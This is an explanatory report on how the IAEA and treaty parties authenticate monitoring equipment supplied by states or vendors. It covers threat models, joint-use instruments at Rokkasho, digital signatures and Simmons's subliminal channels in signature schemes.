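# Authenticating monitoring equipment supplied by states or commercial vendors

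## Who has to trust monitoring equipment, and what authentication means

Agreements on nuclear material and on weapons often depend on instruments inside the inspected country: cameras, seals, radiation detectors, and the computers that collect their readings. Authentication means establishing for the inspecting body that an instrument is what it appears to be and that its data are genuine. This is harder when someone else designed or built the instrument, which is usually the case.

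The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), established in 1957, has much of the practical experience. Its inspections and the accounting checks behind them are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, each member state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

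In the core work of safeguards, inspectors count fuel assemblies and drums of powder, weigh or measure some of them, and compare the results with the operator's records. They cannot be in every plant all year, so cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) lists 1,133 video cameras in place in 2009. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 in 2025, when the IAEA also verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

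Suppose one of those cameras hangs above a spent-fuel pond, the deep pool of water where a reactor's used fuel cools. It takes a picture every few minutes and either stores it until an inspector comes or sends it to Vienna. If someone lifts a cask of fuel out of the pond at night, the pictures should show it.

### The parties and how each could cheat

Several parties have a stake in the pond camera. The inspectorate (here the IAEA) must be able to defend its conclusions as its own. The host state has promised not to divert the fuel, and it wants the inspectorate to confirm this without learning anything else. The facility operator, often a power company, runs the pond and wants as little disruption as possible. The supplier designed or made the camera, and may be another government, a commercial vendor or the host itself. A vendor also answers to the government of the country where it does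 business, which gives that government influence even though it signed no contract.

| Party | Possible motive | What it could do with the pond camera |
|---|---|---|
| Host state or operator | Hide the removal of fuel | Replay yesterday's pictures, or hang a photograph of a full pond in front of the lens |
| Supplier | Spy on the host, or shield a friendly state from detection | Build in a hidden function, such as a radio transmitter or a command that freezes the picture |
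| Vendor's government | Gain leverage, or keep something out of sight | Forbid the company to deliver spare parts, software updates or data |
| Inspectorate's staff | Money, or loyalty to another state | Pass pictures of the plant to a competitor or an intelligence service |

A host can cheat without touching the equipment. The IAEA's 2011 handbook describes how an operator who knows both an instrument's readings and its margin of error could misstate each declaration by an amount within that margin and divert small amounts of material over a long period. The IAEA therefore sometimes withholds an instrument's readings from the operator until technicians have recalibrated it.

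States have had the concern in the last row of the table from the start. INFCIRC/153 (1972), the model for NPT safeguards agreements, requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and lets a state object to a particular inspector. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the full text.

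### Authentication and certification

Arms control specialists call what the host needs certification and what the inspectorate needs authentication. The clearest definitions are in Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), a paper from Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Through certification, the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. Through authentication, the monitoring party gains confidence that the equipment is correct and complete. According to Brotz, both require that the equipment does what the parties agreed and has "no additional functionality". The pond camera's agreed function is to photograph the pond at set intervals. The host would worry about an added microphone, and the inspectorate would worry about a remote command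 to skip a frame.

The two processes are not easy to combine, even though they share a test. The inspectorate wants a tamper-indicating enclosure, a sealed housing that shows evidence of any opening, because the camera will spend months in a building the host controls. The host wants to open that housing and look for a transmitter. Encryption keeps the pictures from outsiders, which the host wants, but if only the inspectorate can decrypt the stream, the host cannot check that it contains only pictures of the pond.

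The host and the inspectorate disagree most sharply over who inspects the equipment last. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that each side will want the final private inspection, because neither can rely on its earlier checks once the other has had the equipment alone. They found much less disagreement about the equipment's design. Of fourteen design principles, including simplicity, full documentation and parts that both sides can inspect, only two mattered to the host alone and two to the inspectorate alone. Both sides also want to ban "black boxes", meaning any element that one party does not fully understand.

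MacArthur and colleagues were writing about nuclear warheads, where the measurements are secret. Less is secret at a spent-fuel pond, so the conflict there is milder. But the IAEA is worse off than a treaty partner in one respect. Two states that inspect each other take turns as host and inspector, and MacArthur and colleagues count on this to discourage hosts from abusing their role. A state under IAEA safeguards is never the inspector, so it has no such deterrent.

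Another difficulty is deciding whose equipment it is. MacArthur and colleagues call most IAEA inspections "inspector-driven", meaning that the inspecting party designs, builds and authenticates the system, then gives the host a chance to certify it. This description fits only if the IAEA and its suppliers count as a single party. For equipment bought on the open market, Brotz proposes a stricter rule, under which the provider is the last party to have had sole control of it. If the host orders the pond camera from a catalogue and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the host is the provider, regardless of who made the camera. The rule is a sensible guard against tampering after delivery, but it doesn't address functions the manufacturer built in before either side saw the camera. For those, Brotz relies on comparing the design with the agreed requirements at every stage of development.

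These problems remain unsolved. US government departments funded expert groups on authentication from the late 1990s, including an Authentication Task Force that first met in September 2000. Looking back over some thirty years, Tolk and Benz (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, called it a continuing challenge to assure the monitor that equipment is authentic while giving the host the same level of assurance.

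### The IAEA's definitions

*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk 2015) describes two senses of "authentication." Authenticating equipment means establishing that its hardware and software report accurately on what they monitor. Authenticating data means establishing, for example, that pictures came from a particular camera in the right time window and have not been altered since. A camera can pass the data test but fail the equipment test. If its maker programmed it to freeze the image on command, the frozen image would still be an unaltered picture from the right camera.

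The IAEA Glossary, which has no legal force but fixes the agency's usage, spreads these two senses over several entries:

- **Authentication measures** give the IAEA assurance that information from safeguards equipment "actually comes from the particular equipment and is genuine". This is mostly the data sense.
- **Equipment validation** is the process that provides assurance that an instrument meets all its required design characteristics and works safely and securely. Where a system combines parts that have each passed separately, the IAEA must still validate the combination.
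- **Equipment authorization** comes after validation and provides assurance that the instrument serves its safeguards purpose, so that inspectors can use its results in verification.
- A **security-critical component** is any hardware or software part that contains confidential or sensitive information critical to the equipment's security.

Once someone has compromised a security-critical component, the IAEA cannot authenticate what the equipment produces or use the equipment for the independent observations on which it bases its conclusions. In the pond camera, the obvious example is the chip that stores the secret key for marking each picture as genuine. If the host or the supplier has a copy of that key, the camera may still take accurate pictures, but the inspectorate no longer has grounds to vouch for them.

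### Why the inspectorate depends on others

An inspectorate that built all its equipment in-house would avoid many of these problems, but the IAEA has never had enough money to do so. The United States and China together account for 45 per cent of its annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an article nuclear-news reposted from the journal *Pearls and Irritations*. In June 2026 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

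The market for these instruments is also small. According to the IAEA handbook, the agency was using more than 100 different types of system in 2011 to measure nuclear material without altering it, and had 964 systems in use in 2009, which averages fewer than ten of each type. Few companies would develop a detector for so few sales unless somebody paid them to.

Governments often pay for monitoring equipment through Member State Support Programmes, voluntary arrangements in which the IAEA asks a member state for money, expertise or equipment beyond the regular budget. Designing and developing instruments is one of the standard forms of help. The agency coordinates the programmes, specifies what it needs, and tests and evaluates the equipment it receives, but a national laboratory may do the design work and have the detailed knowledge that comes with it.

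The donors are also members of the system, and some of them are rivals. In one support task, described in the IAEA's 2025 report, experts from thirteen states and the European Commission helped the agency estimate how long a state would need to build and run an undeclared nuclear plant. The participants included Russia and the United States, as well as Brazil and Germany, whose own nuclear material is under safeguards. The experts advised on method and supplied no hardware. Having many contributors makes it harder for any one of them to bias the result, a protection that an instrument from a single national laboratory lacks.

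Legal requirements, like cost, favor sharing equipment. Paragraph 31 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to "make full use" of the state's own system of accounting for nuclear material and to avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. Paragraph 7 requires the IAEA's verification to include "independent measurements and observations". If the operator already has a good camera above the pond, paragraph 31 favors using its pictures, while paragraph 7 favors installing another camera. The usual compromise is joint-use equipment, whose measurements serve both the IAEA and the operator or a state authority. The IAEA must then authenticate a device that the inspected party also relies on.

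### Hashes, codes, signatures and certificates

Authenticating data relies largely on four cryptographic tools. The simplest is a **hash**, a short value that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing one pixel in a picture produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice construct a second picture with the same hash. Inspectors can check a camera's software by calculating its hash and comparing it with that of a trusted "golden copy", a test that Brotz notes will fail if a single bit differs. They need to read the camera's memory by a route they trust, because doctored software that calculates its own hash could return the expected value.

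A hash contains no secret, so anyone who swaps a picture can calculate a new hash to match. A **shared-key authentication code** prevents this with a secret key held by both the camera and the inspectorate. The camera combines the key with each picture to produce a short code, and the inspectorate repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone without the key cannot produce a matching code. But anyone who can check a code can also forge one, which is a problem if the operator or the host wants to check the pictures too.

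A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys to separate signing from checking. The camera signs each picture with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make one. The IAEA, the operator and the host can therefore all verify the same picture. The signer also cannot easily disown a signed message, a property the IAEA requires for operators' declarations. Because the signature on an old picture stays valid, the camera must sign the time along with the image. Otherwise, the host could pass off last week's picture of the pond as a current one.

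The user also needs to know whose public key it is. A **certificate** is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given device or person. (It is unrelated to certification by the host.) The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key, which the user has to trust without further proof. When states send declarations through the IAEA's encrypted mailbox, the state and the agency choose a certificate authority that they both trust. With a ready-made device, the manufacturer may already have made that choice. A manufacturer who kept a copy of a camera's private key could also sign false pictures that would pass every check described here.

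AI chips raise the same question. An agreement to limit AI computing could rely on remote attestation, a signed report of a chip's identity and the software it is running, and the chip's designer would control the root key. If that designer is a company in one of the rival states, the inspectorate would be relying on a supplier-made instrument whose workings nobody can verify just by looking, as Brotz observes of programmable electronics in general.

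## How the IAEA approves and guards equipment it shares with states

Before the IAEA relies on an instrument that another party also uses, it negotiates a formal joint-use arrangement that sets out who maintains the instrument, and who sees its data and when. The other party may be the plant operator, a state authority, or a regional inspectorate such as Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which runs its own inspections in the European Union. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), by Tolk of Sandia and Zendel of the IAEA, summarizes the rules.

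At a plant that makes plutonium powder for reactor fuel, a neutron counter estimates the plutonium in a closed canister from the neutrons the canister gives off. The operator needs the result for its accounts, and the IAEA needs it to check those accounts. One shared counter costs less than two and takes up less room. It also reduces technicians' radiation exposure and the disruption that inspections cause the operator. Tolk and Zendel described sharing as "the only viable solution" for the IAEA to meet its efficiency goals at highly automated plants.

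They also listed reasons not to share. An operator who knows exactly how the counter performs and sees its readings has a better chance of fooling it. Other states may doubt that the IAEA reached its conclusions independently. The measures needed to authenticate a shared counter may cost more than a second counter. Ten years later, *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) gave much the same list and added that an operator's data may be commercially sensitive.

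### From design to daily use

The IAEA tries to get involved while the plant and the counter are still being designed, because authentication features are expensive and sometimes impossible to add later. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant where long cables carried raw signals from the sensors to the electronics that digitized them. Anyone who could reach a cable could have fed in a false signal, but the builders had not enclosed the cables in tamper-indicating conduit. Workers later had to fit several hundred metres of it, with sealed junction boxes. Placing the electronics next to the sensors would have made much of the conduit unnecessary.

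The counter then needs two security reviews. Before the IAEA authorizes any instrument for safeguards, either its own experts must review the design for weaknesses or an outside team must carry out a vulnerability assessment. For shared equipment, the IAEA also requires an assessment of the system as the parties will use it, because a counter that is secure when only inspectors use it may not be secure once a cable connects it to the operator's control room. The Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who heads the IAEA's inspection department, must approve each joint-use arrangement.

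After installation, the IAEA checks the counter and puts it under its own seal or a seal it shares with its partner. The operator may then not open the counter without an inspector present. The counter needs the same protection during shipping and storage, and Tolk and colleagues warn that a locked cabinet is not normally enough. Inspectors also examine the housings and conduits at random. These checks can require scaffolding, and the operator has to supply an escort.

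The partner can propose a software update, but the IAEA must approve it and will usually install it. A large change may require a new vulnerability review. IAEA staff also do all maintenance on security-critical components, so a counter that fails during production may stay out of service until they arrive. The operator does not pay for this maintenance. The arrangement should specify in advance who calibrates the counter and who does other routine work. Each system also needs a recovery plan for re-establishing its authenticity after a suspected breach.

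*Spent Fuel NDA Project* (Baldwin, 2014), a Sandia study of instruments for measuring used fuel, recommends that only one party be able to change the settings of a shared instrument. If both parties can, the inspectorate has to authenticate the commands sent to the instrument as well as the data it produces.

### The adversary the IAEA assumes

Security reviewers need to decide whom they are defending against. For the IAEA, according to Tolk and colleagues, it is the facility operator with the support of the host state. Tolk and Zendel call this the "National Level Threat" and give it these abilities:

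- It knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys.
- It can probably get a copy of the equipment and practise on it.
- It has a nation's computing power, expert cryptographers, and perhaps knowledge of operating-system flaws that nobody has published.
- It can make an exact counterfeit of a housing that it damaged while breaking in.
- It has plenty of time, and can reach every cable and component outside the tamper-indicating enclosures.

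These assumptions rule out several simple defences. Keeping the design secret does not help if the adversary already has it. A sturdy housing is not enough if a workshop can produce an identical one, so each housing needs a feature the workshop cannot copy. Even a perfect housing protects only what is inside it, so the host could still place a radiation source beside the neutron counter to raise its reading, or shielding to lower it.

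Timing can also help an operator evade monitoring. If a motion sensor triggers a camera in a storage room and the operator can detect the trigger signal, it can move loads at different speeds until it finds one too slow to trigger the camera. Tolk and Zendel therefore want the IAEA to disguise the signal. They also point out that an operator with live access to the data will know when an instrument has failed and could move material then.

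The model describes what a state could do but doesn't estimate how likely any state is to do it. Tolk and Zendel address likelihood by discussing whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment or data, which they say people often ask. They answer that without adequate protection, the only valid reply is "I don't know". That is a fair point about the evidence, since a successful forgery would leave no record, but it doesn't establish how much protection is worth paying for.

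### "Why don't you trust us?"

An operator that has helped pay for a counter may well take offence if it cannot open the case or see the results. Tolk and Zendel report that frustrated partners ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that the trust these partners want would, in many cases, let the partners alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA's conclusion would then depend on the honesty of the party it was checking. Only the Director General could order that degree of trust, and without such an order staff must treat the partner as a potential adversary.

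The disagreement arises partly because the operator takes authentication as a judgment of its character, while the IAEA is considering what it could defend to other governments. An inspector may be quite sure that the plant's managers are honest, but a neighbouring state with no reason to share that confidence will want independent evidence.

Authentication can also protect an honest operator. Tolk and colleagues note that errors or tampering in an unauthenticated system could put a legitimate plant under suspicion of diverting material and lead to a costly, disruptive investigation. This is a good reason for the operator to accept the seals, but a weaker reason for withholding the readings, which the IAEA does for a different reason.

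### Why the operator declares first

An operator who knows an instrument's error can tailor its declarations to that error, so Tolk and Zendel say the IAEA should not share data until it has the operator's declaration. They also count any unencrypted data that leaves a tamper-indicating enclosure as already shared.

Suppose the neutron counter reads 0.5 per cent low, and the operator, which has better instruments, knows that each canister holds 10 kg of plutonium.

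| | Operator declares first | Operator sees the reading first |
|---|---|---|
| True content | 10.00 kg | 10.00 kg |
| IAEA reading | 9.95 kg | 9.95 kg |
| Declaration | 10.00 kg | 9.95 kg |
| Gap the IAEA sees | 50 g | None |
| Plutonium missing from the accounts | None | 50 g |

In the right-hand column, the operator can remove 50 g the next time it opens the canister, and the books will still balance. After 160 canisters it has 8 kg, which is one "significant quantity", the amount of plutonium the IAEA assumes might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. The false declarations also hide the fault in the counter. If the declarations were honest, the IAEA would see the same 50 g gap on canister after canister and know that something needed recalibrating.

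An operator that has to declare without seeing the reading takes a much bigger risk. If it declares 10 kg as 9.95 kg and the counter reads 0.5 per cent high, the gap is 100 g. Even an accurate counter would eventually reveal a steady 50 g shortfall in the declarations. If individual readings scatter by about 50 g, the average of 160 readings is uncertain by only about 4 g.

If the counter always reads 0.5 per cent low, the operator can work out the error from past canisters and exploit it on future ones, even if the IAEA releases each reading only after the declaration. The IAEA therefore has reason to recalibrate before releasing readings, and to keep some from the operator permanently, as Tolk and Zendel allow. Waiting can be a burden for a plant that needs the results to run its process, and Tolk and colleagues say that joint use may not be appropriate in such a case.

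### What happened at Rokkasho

The IAEA tried sharing equipment on a large scale at Rokkasho in northern Japan, a plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year by dissolving it and separating out the plutonium and uranium. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that a small German plant at Karlsruhe got about 300 kg of plutonium a year from 30 tonnes of fuel. At that ratio, Rokkasho would produce about 8 tonnes a year, and the 160 canisters in the example would be about a fifth of its annual output. A 1 per cent error on 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. According to Ehinger and Johnson, everyone recognized from the start that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a plant of this size.

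More than fifty experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA discussed the problem between 1988 and 1992. They preferred independent instruments for the inspectors, but expected that shortages of money and space would sometimes force the IAEA to use the operator's. Rokkasho ended up with more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Most of them serve both the IAEA and the Japanese state, and some serve the operator too. Ehinger and Johnson describe several different ways of sharing:

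| Equipment | Who uses it | How the IAEA handled authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure gauges on the 12 most important tanks | IAEA and state | Separate, authenticated gauges on the tanks' measuring lines |
| Sensors on 80 less important vessels | IAEA, state and operator | A split signal from the operator's sensors to cabinets belonging to the inspectors |
| Sampling system | Operator, IAEA and state | Separate detectors that track the inspectors' sample containers |
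| Counter for drums of waste | Operator only | None: the IAEA dropped a plan for joint use because it could not justify the cost |

The sampling system is an example of adapting a machine that the operator owns. Pneumatic tubes carry small containers at 20 metres per second from the tanks to a laboratory. If someone stopped a container on the way and diluted the sample, even an accurate laboratory measurement would not describe the liquid in the tank. The inspectors' own detectors record when each container passes and how long the trip takes, so a stop should show up as a delay.

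The IAEA and Japan have run the laboratory jointly since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. It avoids the delay and expense of shipping every sample to Austria, but it is a single point of failure for the inspectors. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes a decision to use the operator's own laboratory as a backup. That laboratory was not designed for safeguards, and the plan's difficulties include authenticating both the samples and the methods of analysis.

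The experience left Ehinger and Johnson sceptical of sharing. Most of the systems were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them raised the total cost significantly. They recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever possible. They suspect the IAEA might have spent less by owning and controlling the equipment outright, but accept that lack of space will always force some sharing.

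Starting earlier would have helped, but an early start alone was not enough. The operator gave the IAEA preliminary design information at a very early stage, but the IAEA could not yet state its requirements, and the operator's contracts made the design very hard to change.

The IAEA has tried to apply these lessons next door at J-MOX, a plant that will turn Rokkasho's plutonium into reactor fuel. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues) describes plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, with ownership split between the IAEA, the state and the operator. A joint technical committee, set up in 2006, must approve each piece of shared equipment before it moves to the next stage of development.

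But early planning has drawbacks when construction runs late. The builders meant to finish J-MOX in 2012, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and resumed work on the main building only in September 2022. Chew and colleagues warn that equipment could age and software become outdated before the plant opens. The Rokkasho plant has also had many delays, and *Rokkasho Redux*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, questions whether it will ever operate.

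### Sharing with Euratom

Euratom is an unusual partner because it is also an inspectorate. Baldwin explains that an instrument it shares with the IAEA falls under the IAEA's joint-use policy, the safeguards agreement between the two bodies, and a separate partnership agreement. The two inspectorates may still set different requirements for it. Tolk and Zendel's rule that partners be treated as potential adversaries has no exception for regional inspectorates, so the IAEA must be able to reach its own conclusion from a Euratom instrument as well.

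The IAEA and Euratom have worked closely in practice. At Karlsruhe, IAEA inspectors had open access to the files they needed and coordinated their work with Euratom's, which Ehinger and Johnson say saved time for the inspectors and the operator. According to the IAEA's guide to designing reprocessing plants, the European Community decided to set up laboratories at the large plants at Sellafield in England and La Hague in France to avoid the risk, cost and delay of transporting samples.

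Euratom and the IAEA may both need data from the plants that will pack used fuel for permanent burial. Finch and colleagues chose such a plant, based on a Swedish design, as one of the most promising places for shared equipment. Its cranes and transporters will have to weigh and track every load anyway, and the data are unlikely to be commercially sensitive. An inspectorate could follow the fuel by comparing weights and movements, and might then need fewer or shorter inspections.

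The drawback is that the fuel cannot be measured again after burial. Baldwin raises questions that the parties would need to settle first, including whether a failed measurement stops the fuel from going forward and whether any one party can block it alone. The operator might also want the readings, for example to calculate how much heat each burial canister will produce, but it would still have to make its declaration before seeing them.

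### Bought parts and outside designers

The adversary is assumed to know everything except the secret keys. Equipment is secure against such an adversary only if nobody along the supply chain has given the keys away or built in a way around them. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a 2017 Sandia paper by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, looks for such vulnerabilities at each stage of an instrument's life. A manufacturer may outsource a component to another factory. A designer may disable an unwanted feature, such as a Bluetooth radio, through software, so that somebody can later switch it back on. Someone could intercept a shipment at customs, or alter a unit that the IAEA has sent back to the vendor.

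Buying ordinary commercial products saves money but makes these problems harder to control. The IAEA's design guide warns that adding authentication to off-the-shelf equipment can be difficult and expensive. Specialized products, by contrast, have so few buyers that an order may reveal the user. Haddal and colleagues recommend auditing vendors, collecting equipment directly from the manufacturer, and obtaining software and its hash by separate routes. Their paper describes generic risks and where an attack could happen, but it doesn't identify a flaw in any particular IAEA instrument or establish whether an attack has occurred.

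The IAEA also tests equipment at its headquarters before installing it. A typical test of an unattended system lasts 90 days, the usual interval between inspectors' visits. This is a good way to find parts that fail early, but a hidden function could stay inactive until the test ended.

Independent review is a stronger safeguard against a biased supplier. According to Haddal and colleagues, when one member state's support programme develops an instrument, a different state's programme reviews it for vulnerabilities. This makes it harder for the developer's government to hide a flaw. The second laboratory may still be unable to see inside a commercial chip, and any change made after the review can introduce a new weakness.

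The J-MOX plant illustrates how few specialists are available. Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is developing a system under contract to the plant's operator that will measure plutonium left inside the production equipment. The IAEA needs to split that system's signals securely and authenticate its share, so it asked the US support programme for help from the same laboratory. Los Alamos knows the system best, but for that reason someone else should judge whether the result is secure. The project has also standardized components and data-collection software across its systems. This lowers costs, but a flaw in a common part would affect every system that used it.

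Some critics think the IAEA has been too quick to adopt equipment its suppliers already had. An article published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organization, cites two types of seal that US laboratories developed for domestic use. Laboratory staff said they had modified the seals for the IAEA, but the article's own examination found only very minor changes. This matters because a domestic seal mainly guards against thieves. The government is on the same side as the people who check the seal, whereas under IAEA safeguards it is the one suspected of cheating.

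### When the equipment falls short

Equipment that fails some of the joint-use requirements may still be usable if the IAEA and its partner agree, case by case, on extra measures to make up for the weakness. For instance, if inspectors cannot protect a cable, they might test it with a portable instrument at each visit or make surprise measurements of their own.

If no extra measure is good enough, the IAEA may still use the data to check for consistency. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings by hand from the operator's paper chart recorders on 25 tanks and used them to resolve discrepancies. Nobody had authenticated the recorders, but Ehinger and Johnson argue that falsifying several of them by hand so that their readings agreed would have taken great effort. The argument is weaker for a modern plant, where one program could alter every record at once.

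The IAEA's design guide offers a better basis for using such data, suggesting that not every sensor needs authentication if its data can be compared with those from independent or authenticated sensors. For example, if an authenticated gauge shows 500 litres leaving one tank, the operator's unauthenticated gauge on the next tank should show 500 litres arriving. A mismatch gives inspectors a reason to investigate. A match is weaker evidence because a cheating operator would try to produce one, but the operator's reading would have to fit a number that the operator cannot change.

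A compromised security-critical component is a more serious problem because it can make false data look authenticated. If the host has the neutron counter's signing key, a genuine reading of 9.95 kg and an invented one would arrive in Vienna with equally valid signatures. The IAEA would have to trust the host that the reading was genuine, so it couldn't use the reading as independent support for the host's declaration.

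The same thing can happen without a stolen key. Baldwin imagines sealed electronics that sign whatever arrives along an unprotected cable. If the operator disconnects the detector and attaches a pulse generator, the electronics will sign the false pulses, which will then pass every cryptographic check.

To recover from a breach, the IAEA would have to replace or recheck the component and issue new keys. It would also need to establish when the breach occurred, since any later reading would be in doubt. Inspectors can remeasure a canister of powder that is still in storage, but not used fuel that is already underground.

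## How sensor data are signed, sent and copied from operators' instruments

Readings from a neutron counter at a plutonium plant may travel thousands of kilometres to the IAEA in Vienna, through cables, computers and the public internet, and the IAEA controls only part of that route. Cryptography can protect a reading along the whole route but cannot correct one that was wrong at the start. This is a bigger problem when an inspectorate copies data from the operator's own instruments.

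### One reading's path to Vienna

Suppose the counter measures a canister at 02:14 one night and finds 9.95 kg of plutonium. The reading then goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed electronics | Circuits beside the detector turn its pulses into a number | Feeding in a false signal between detector and electronics |
| Time stamp and counter | The electronics add the date, "02:14" and "reading 4,127" | Replaying an old reading, or quietly dropping one |
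| Signature | A private key signs the weight, time and count together | Altering the reading, or substituting one from another device |
| Encryption | The electronics scramble the signed packet | Eavesdropping |
| Transmission | A protected connection carries the packet over the internet | Reaching the equipment through the network |
| Checking | Computers in Vienna check the signature, time and count | Slipping a forged or repeated packet into the records |

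The electronics have to add the time and the count before they sign, for the same reason that the pond camera has to sign the time with its picture. The clock also needs protection, because an operator who could set it forward could take readings dated tomorrow while the plutonium was still there. The count reveals missing readings, which a time stamp alone may not do if the instrument takes readings at irregular intervals. If reading 4,128 follows 4,126, inspectors in Vienna know that one is missing.

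Encryption hides a packet's contents but not the fact that it was sent. A motion-triggered camera sends more data when something moves, so an eavesdropper could learn a good deal by measuring the traffic. The IAEA handbook's remedy is to pad the data so that its volume reveals less. The IAEA transmits data using commercial hardware that creates an encrypted tunnel through the internet. Independent experts assessed this hardware at several sites and found it properly configured.

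Inspectors then compare the reading with the operator's declaration, typically some weeks later. By then, they know from a valid signature that the packet came from a device holding the counter's private key, but they still have to judge whether the counter measured the right canister and did so correctly.

### Battery levels and commands

The instrument also reports on its own condition, including its temperature, battery level, remaining storage and any sign of tampering. For equipment that reports remotely, IAEA technicians normally review these data every day, though the review may be up to three working days late. The instrument has to sign these reports, because an operator who could forge a report of "no tampering" could hide a break-in.

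Some health data must be secret as well. The handbook gives the example of a failed backup battery. An adversary who learned of the failure would know that cutting the mains supply would switch off the instrument. The secrecy can end once a technician replaces the battery.

Commands sent to the instruments carry similar risks. From Vienna, the IAEA can set an instrument's clock, refocus a camera, change how often a sensor takes readings or install new software. Without authentication, the host could send its own command to point the camera at a wall. Some commands also need encryption, since an operator who saw the IAEA adjusting a motion trigger might work out how to avoid setting it off.

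### Why a shared key is not enough

In the arrangement described so far, the host cannot check what the instrument sends abroad. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on this problem for a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The monitoring side wanted to put unmanned seismic stations on the host's territory to record vibrations from any underground explosion. It feared that the host would replace a recording of an explosion with one of a quiet day. The host feared that the stations would be used for spying if they sent encrypted messages abroad.

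A shared key cannot satisfy both the host and the monitor. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a station that adds an agreed suffix to each reading and encrypts the two together. The monitor accepts a message only if the decrypted text ends in that suffix. If the host has the key in advance, it can read the message, but it can also encrypt an invented reading with the same suffix. The monitor could instead use a new key for each message and give it to the host after the message is sent, but then the host could not find improper information until it had left the country.

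A pair of keys removes this dilemma by letting the host read each message before forwarding it, but not forge one. The station encrypts with a secret key, and the host holds the matching public key, which only decrypts. In Simmons's example, the station adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts the resulting 64 bits. If the host substitutes a random 64-bit message, the chance that it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros is 1 in 65,536. Modern signatures are much longer, so guessing one is hopeless.

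The host could still be falsely accused, because a monitor that built the station may have kept a copy of its secret key and could forge evidence of an explosion. Simmons's later paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposes chaining two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the one it contributed. In the simplest case, the station would contain one signing unit from each side, and a reading would count only with both signatures. Neither side could then forge a reading alone, and a third country would have reason to believe the record.

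Simmons considered this a complete technical solution, reached after nearly two decades of development. But he assumed that a suitable sensor system already existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data, which leaves out much of the difficulty of authenticating equipment.

### Messages hidden in a signature

A host that can read every message may still miss information hidden in the signatures. Simmons discovered this way of hiding information and called it a subliminal channel.

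His simplest version gives the station two secret keys instead of one. A message encrypted with either key decrypts correctly with the host's public key, so the host sees an ordinary reading with the right suffix. The monitor knows both secret keys and can tell which one the station used. The first key could mean 0 and the second 1, which gives the monitor one extra bit per message. The second key also doubles the number of messages that pass as genuine, but a random forgery still succeeds only one time in 32,768.

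Signature schemes that use random numbers can carry far more hidden data, without that drawback. Simmons demonstrated this with a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, in which the signer picks a new random number for every signature. Each message therefore has a vast number of valid signatures, and the signer can use a secret message in place of the random number.

Small numbers show how this works. Everyone knows the prime number 23, the base 5 and the station's public key, 10. The public key is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, and the exponent 3 is the station's secret key. To sign the reading 8, the station:

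1. picks a number *r*;
2. calculates *x*, the remainder when 5^*r* is divided by 23;
3. finds a *y* for which 3*x* + *ry* leaves the remainder 8 when divided by 22.

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). The host checks it by confirming that 10^*x* · *x*^*y* and 5^8 leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

| Number the station picks (*r*) | Signature (*x*, *y*) | Host's calculation | Expected result |
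|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (17, 19) | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | (11, 7) | 16 | 16 |

Both signatures are valid for the same reading, and the host has no reason to prefer one to the other. The monitor knows the secret key, so it can put *x* and *y* back into the equation in step 3 and solve for *r* to recover the hidden 7 or 9. Anyone could find *r* by trial and error in this example, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

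In this version, the monitor needs the station's secret signing key to read the hidden message, and with that key it could also forge readings. If the monitor wanted its evidence to convince other countries, it would have to conceal that it had the key.

Widely used signature standards can also contain hidden channels. *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) examined the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US government standard related to ElGamal's scheme. The earliest hidden channels carried only a couple of bits per signature, but by the time of *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the most popular schemes could potentially conceal a couple of hundred.

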